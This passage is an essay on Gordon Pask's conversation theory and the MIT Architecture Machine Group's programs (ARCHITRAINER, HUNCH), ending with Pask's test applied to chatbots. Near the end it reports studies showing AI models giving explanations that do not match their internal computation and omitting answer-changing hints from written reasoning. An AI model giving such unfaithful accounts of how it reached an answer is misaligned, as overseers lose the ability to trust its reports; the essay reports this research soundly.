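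Pask sees no reason in principle why such a system could not exist, but he says it would not be inanimate, so he avoids calling it "artificial". This is partly a dispute about a word, because people could build something and still regard it as alive. His view also follows from his theory, since a machine that sustained a P Individual, and observed itself doing so, would have what Pask considered essential to a mind.

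He held much the same view ten years later. In *Micro Man*, a popular book about people and computers, Pask and Curran (1982) proposed a single species, "mind", which might live in people, in machines or in things nobody had yet imagined. They thought the distinctions between human and machine thought, and between living and non-living things, were becoming untenable. They wrote that computers that could think, converse and act like human beings were "still a long way off", partly because engineers had designed computers to take one logical step after another, a restriction they considered unnecessary.

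The book is less strict than the essay. Pask and Curran use the term "artificial intelligence" without Pask's earlier reservation about it. They also call computers a species in their own right, because computers could already design other computers and automatic machinery could build them with little human help. By the essay's standard, an observer would also have needed to hear one machine ask another how it knew that the design would work.

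## What did Pask and the Architecture Machine Group do with the idea, and who uses it now?

The one practical proposal in Pask's essay is that, with "some minor augmentation", the architecture machine could act as a codesigner to a human designer, much as CASTE acted as a tutor to a student. Pask had discussed the technicalities with Negroponte's group and thought the change feasible. His experience with CASTE suggested that it would be "well worthwhile". He includes a hand-drawn diagram but leaves the details to the reader.

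### The codesigner

The rest of the essay indicates that the machine would have needed a description of part of architecture at both of Pask's levels (what a designer may do and what a designer may know) and a way to display them. Students using CASTE marked topics on such a display with tokens. A designer might have marked the stair as the aim and worked first on floor heights and the space available. The machine would have asked the designer to explain each topic and how they knew it, and kept the exchange going until the answers met Pask's conditions. It would also have had to keep the exchange at the interface, where an observer could record it.

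Most of this carries over easily from teaching to design, except the description of the subject. Someone could map probability theory before the student arrived, because the theory already existed, but nobody can map a building that the designer has yet to think of. Pask knew this. He wrote in 1969, in a passage Negroponte quotes later in the book, that the goal of a design "nearly always will be underspecified". He also notes in the essay that a fixed domain is more restrictive than necessary, and that CASTE could already run a procedure that let the domain grow, within limits. He does not explain how such a procedure would cope with a designer who changes the brief halfway through, so "minor" looks optimistic.

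The group apparently never built the codesigner. Temizel, who worked through Pask's papers in Vienna, describes it as a proposal and reports no working version. A possible reason appears in Negroponte's introduction to the book, where he admits that the group too often worked on better operating systems, fancier graphics and more reliable hardware, and so avoided the question of what makes intelligence or architecture.

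### Letters, terminals and students

Pask and the group nevertheless dealt with each other for several years. The letters of 1972 concern the architect Chris Abel. Pask was the outside tutor for Abel's final thesis at the Architectural Association in 1967–68, and Abel then became his student at Brunel. In 1972 Pask arranged an invitation and the money for Abel to spend a semester at MIT as a research affiliate, with access to the group's computers.

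In *Brief History of the North American Gordon Pask Archive*, Pangaro recalls that the basement laboratory of Pask's company held three bulky display terminals that Negroponte had sent as part payment for services. They were among the first commercial devices on which a computer could draw diagrams in response to a user. Pangaro does not specify the services, but the payment shows that Pask, a friend who had contributed an introduction, also did paid work.

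The group's most lasting contribution to Pask's work was Pangaro himself. He had studied artificial intelligence at MIT, found it unconvincing as an account of human thought, and joined the group's research staff. Negroponte introduced him to Pask at the laboratory in 1976. In *Winky Dink and Me*, Pangaro describes Pask's role there as "genius critic and cybernetician of conversation". Pangaro enrolled as Negroponte's first doctoral student, but left after a few weeks, with Negroponte's good wishes, to follow Pask to England. He became Pask's doctoral student and worked with him for more than ten years, partly on training software for the British Admiralty. Much of the later work on conversation theory in software came out of Pask's circle, with Pangaro as one of the main programmers.

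### ARCHITRAINER

Abel first planned to sort architects into psychological types by their responses to architecture. During his semester at MIT, he turned this plan into ARCHITRAINER, a program that simulated a particular client to teach student architects how that client saw buildings.

Pask had pointed Abel to the psychologist George Kelly, who held that people see the world through personal "constructs", each a contrast between two poles. Abel used Kelly's interview method to find a real person's constructs. Abel showed the person photographs of three houses and asked in what important way two were alike and different from the third. If the person said two were modern and the third traditional, modern–traditional was one of their constructs. Abel repeated this with other sets of three. The person then rated 36 houses on each of 12 constructs, from 1 at one pole to 5 at the other. The resulting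 grid of 432 ratings was the "client" inside the machine.

The student sat at a teletypewriter in front of the 36 photographs and worked through three sets of exercises. In the first, the student did a short version of the interview, to show where the ratings came from. The second covered one construct at a time. At first the program gave the client's ratings of two houses and asked the student to predict a third, and by the fourth exercise the student had to predict all three. The program accepted any answer at the correct end of the scale, so if the client had rated a house 1, the student could say 1 or 2. A student who failed got the same exercise with other houses, and after another failure went back to an easier one. In the last set, the program named a house and asked for three others that the client would think similar. It compared the reply with groups it had calculated from the whole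 grid.

Temizel reports successful tests at MIT and at Portsmouth Polytechnic, where Abel rebuilt the program in 1975, but gives no scores. Success here means that students learned to predict the client's ratings, a useful skill for an architect. A student who can rate unfamiliar houses as the client would must have some procedure for doing so, and such a procedure is close to what Pask calls a concept.

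But ARCHITRAINER did not hold a conversation that Pask's observer could call intelligent. The student never had to explain a rating or how they had reached it, and could not ask the client why a house with a flat roof counted as traditional. The program could answer only with more ratings. Abel saw a related weakness in that ARCHITRAINER, unlike CASTE, did not study how the student learned, adapt its strategy to suit, or keep a model of the student's own constructs. He planned a second version with colour video screens but never built it.

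### HUNCH

HUNCH, the group's program for interpreting freehand sketches, has a stronger reputation for being based on Pask's ideas. Temizel describes it as based on conversation theory, but Negroponte's account in the second chapter of *Soft Architecture Machines* supports a much weaker claim.

Negroponte does credit Pask there, for a proposal about how a computer should come to know its user. Following some work with Pask, he and two colleagues proposed in 1972 that the machine should have three models:

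- its model of the user, including habits of drawing and attitudes to architecture
- its model of the user's model of the machine
- its model of the user's model of its model of the user

The second model matters because people leave out what they expect a listener to fill in. If the machine correctly guesses that a user meant a door to be within a wall, it can also infer that the user expected it to guess. Negroponte compares the third model to human relations. If Ann likes Ben but thinks he believes she dislikes him, her idea of what he believes can matter more than what she thinks of him. Negroponte suggests that two parties know each other well when the third model converges with the first.

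These levels closely resemble a scheme that the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and two colleagues published in 1966 for studying married couples. They compared each partner's view of an issue, what each thought the other's view was, and what each thought the other believed their view to be. Pask recommended Laing's work to Abel for ARCHITRAINER, so he may well have brought the same idea to HUNCH. If so, part of what he gave the group came from Laing and his colleagues rather than from his own theory.

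The working program, HUNCH, relied on simpler evidence. It recorded the pen's position and pressure 200 times a second, and kept this record in two forms, one in the order of drawing and one as a picture. It used speed and pressure to infer what the user meant to draw. It treated a quick, sloppy square as a square, but if someone drew the same wobbly shape slowly, it kept the rounded corners, on the assumption that they were intended. It also had to infer when the end of one line should join another. Early versions joined lines too readily in small details, which made the bars of a window look like starfish.

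Negroponte writes of these operations, "Nowhere has learning been involved." He wonders whether any part of HUNCH did more than process the syntax of a drawing. He compares the program to a person who watches someone sketch and stays silent until asked, or until something conflicts. This restraint was a deliberate courtesy to the designer, whose vague lines HUNCH left alone. Pask's B has nearly the opposite role, which is to ask questions.

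The same chapter describes a case where asking a question could have helped. Designers often draw over a line several times, either to reinforce it or to correct it, and it isn't always possible to tell which from their speed and pressure. A partner could find out at once by asking "Do you mean this wall to be here?", and could start a conversation in Pask's sense by then asking how the designer had decided. Negroponte sees nothing wrong with a machine that asks what its user means. HUNCH was also concerned with what a person means, as Pask was, but it inferred this from how the person drew.

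### Graphical Conversation Theory

The group later tried to make Pask's theory central to its work. In Graphical Conversation Theory, it proposed a five-year, $1.42 million research programme to the National Science Foundation. The programme would have combined computer graphics, conversation theory and several of the group's other projects. The proposal failed, and Temizel does not say why.

The proposal probably dates from 1976. Slides from a lecture by Pangaro (2018), *Can we design machines to be more humane?*, show pages labelled as the group's proposal to the foundation in that year, though without the title. The sum was large for a laboratory that had relied on small, overlapping grants. The proposal failed, so the group never tested Pask's theory on the scale it had planned, but this doesn't show that the theory was wrong.

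### Pask's followers

Pangaro opens his 2018 lecture with the proposal and returns to it near the end, where he asks whether technology will now allow more conversational machines. His first principle for software designers is that an ethical interface must at least make its actions and intentions (the "what" and the "why") reliably clear. His second is that a humane interface must let the understanding or action of at least one participant develop, so that trust can grow.

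Pangaro's example is a machine that recommends a pizzeria. One version says that Luigi's is the best and rudely refuses to say why. Another explains that Luigi's suits the user's tastes, is reliable and fairly priced, and buys its ingredients locally. The second version is better but still falls short of Pask's conditions, because a list of reasons explains only the choice. The user would also have to ask how the machine came to know that Luigi's was reliable, and the machine would have to be able to ask the user the same kind of question. Pangaro's rule demands less than Pask's definition and is easier for a designer to follow.

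Architects and artists have mostly taken up a different part of Pask's work, his machines that respond to people and to each other. In 2018 Pangaro's students in Detroit worked on a new version of *Colloquy of Mobiles*, an installation Pask made for a London exhibition in 1968. Large figures hung from the ceiling and acted out a courtship with beams of light and mirrors, and visitors could join in with a torch. Temizel counts such works, and several interactive buildings and sculptures of the following decades, as part of a "Paskian school" of architecture. They continue his interest in shared control, but the essay's definition of intelligence plays little part in them, because a mobile that responds to light with light cannot explain anything.

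### A chatbot and a stair

Unlike any of the group's machines, chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) can explain almost anything in ordinary language. Pask died in 1996 and made no claim about them, but his four conditions can still be applied to a chatbot, with the stair as the topic.

Suppose A, whose understanding is in question, is a chatbot and B is a person, and they agree on the measurements and limits from the earlier example. The person asks the chatbot to explain the stair, and a current chatbot can easily give the figures for 16 risers and show that they fit. The person could also have given that explanation and the chatbot could have asked for it, so the first condition is met.

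The two conditions about the domain depend on the people who set up the exchange. If they have listed what may count as an explanation, an observer can check the chatbot's answers against the list. Most people who talk to chatbots never make such a list. They speak ordinary English about whatever comes up, and Pask thought an observer would struggle to stay impartial in that case.

The second condition, in which B asks how A knows, is the difficult one. The chatbot gives the same rule the person would have given, which is to divide the height by the largest riser allowed and round up. If the height changes, it applies the rule again and gets the right stair. The designer with the old drawing could not give the rule or apply it to a new height. The dispute is over whether the chatbot's reply describes the procedure that produced the number 16.

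Direct evidence shows that such replies can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1.

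Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The hint resembles the old drawing, because in most of these cases the model had in effect copied the answer and then presented a derivation.

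The two results show that a fluent and correct answer to "How do you know?" is poor evidence of what happened inside the machine, though they don't show that a chatbot's account is always false. Much stronger models have replaced all three, and these percentages may not hold for the newer ones.

Whether this matters for Pask's test depends on how one reads the test. Read literally, it requires only that A's answer match one that B could have given, and the school method does. Pask, however, treats the answer as the expression of a memory, which is a procedure that can rebuild the concept. The chatbot arguably passes on this reading too. It can use the rule it stated to design a new stair, so it has a procedure of the right kind, whether or not it used that procedure the first time. People, too, often give a tidy derivation for something they first saw at a glance. On balance, the chatbot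 has a good claim to understand the stair, provided that the observer changes the height several times and does not rely on the chatbot's account of how it got the answer.

Pask also requires A to be a P Individual apart from the exchange, which is harder to settle. The chatbot's procedures persist, since it can design stairs for someone else tomorrow. A sceptic will reply that they persist only as a stored file, which a company runs when a customer asks, and that nothing in the chatbot reproduces itself. Yet Pask counted characters in plays as P Individuals, and Hamlet also depends on a printed text and actors. To exclude a chatbot's persona, Pask would have to explain how it differs from such a character.

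These difficulties largely disappear if the designer is A and the chatbot is B, because the machine then no longer needs a mental life. It has to ask for explanations, be able to give matching ones, and persist until the designer's answers meet the conditions. A chatbot that kept asking how the designer knew would be close to the codesigner Pask proposed to Negroponte's group. It would be useless in this role if it praised the first answer and moved on, however well it understood stairs.
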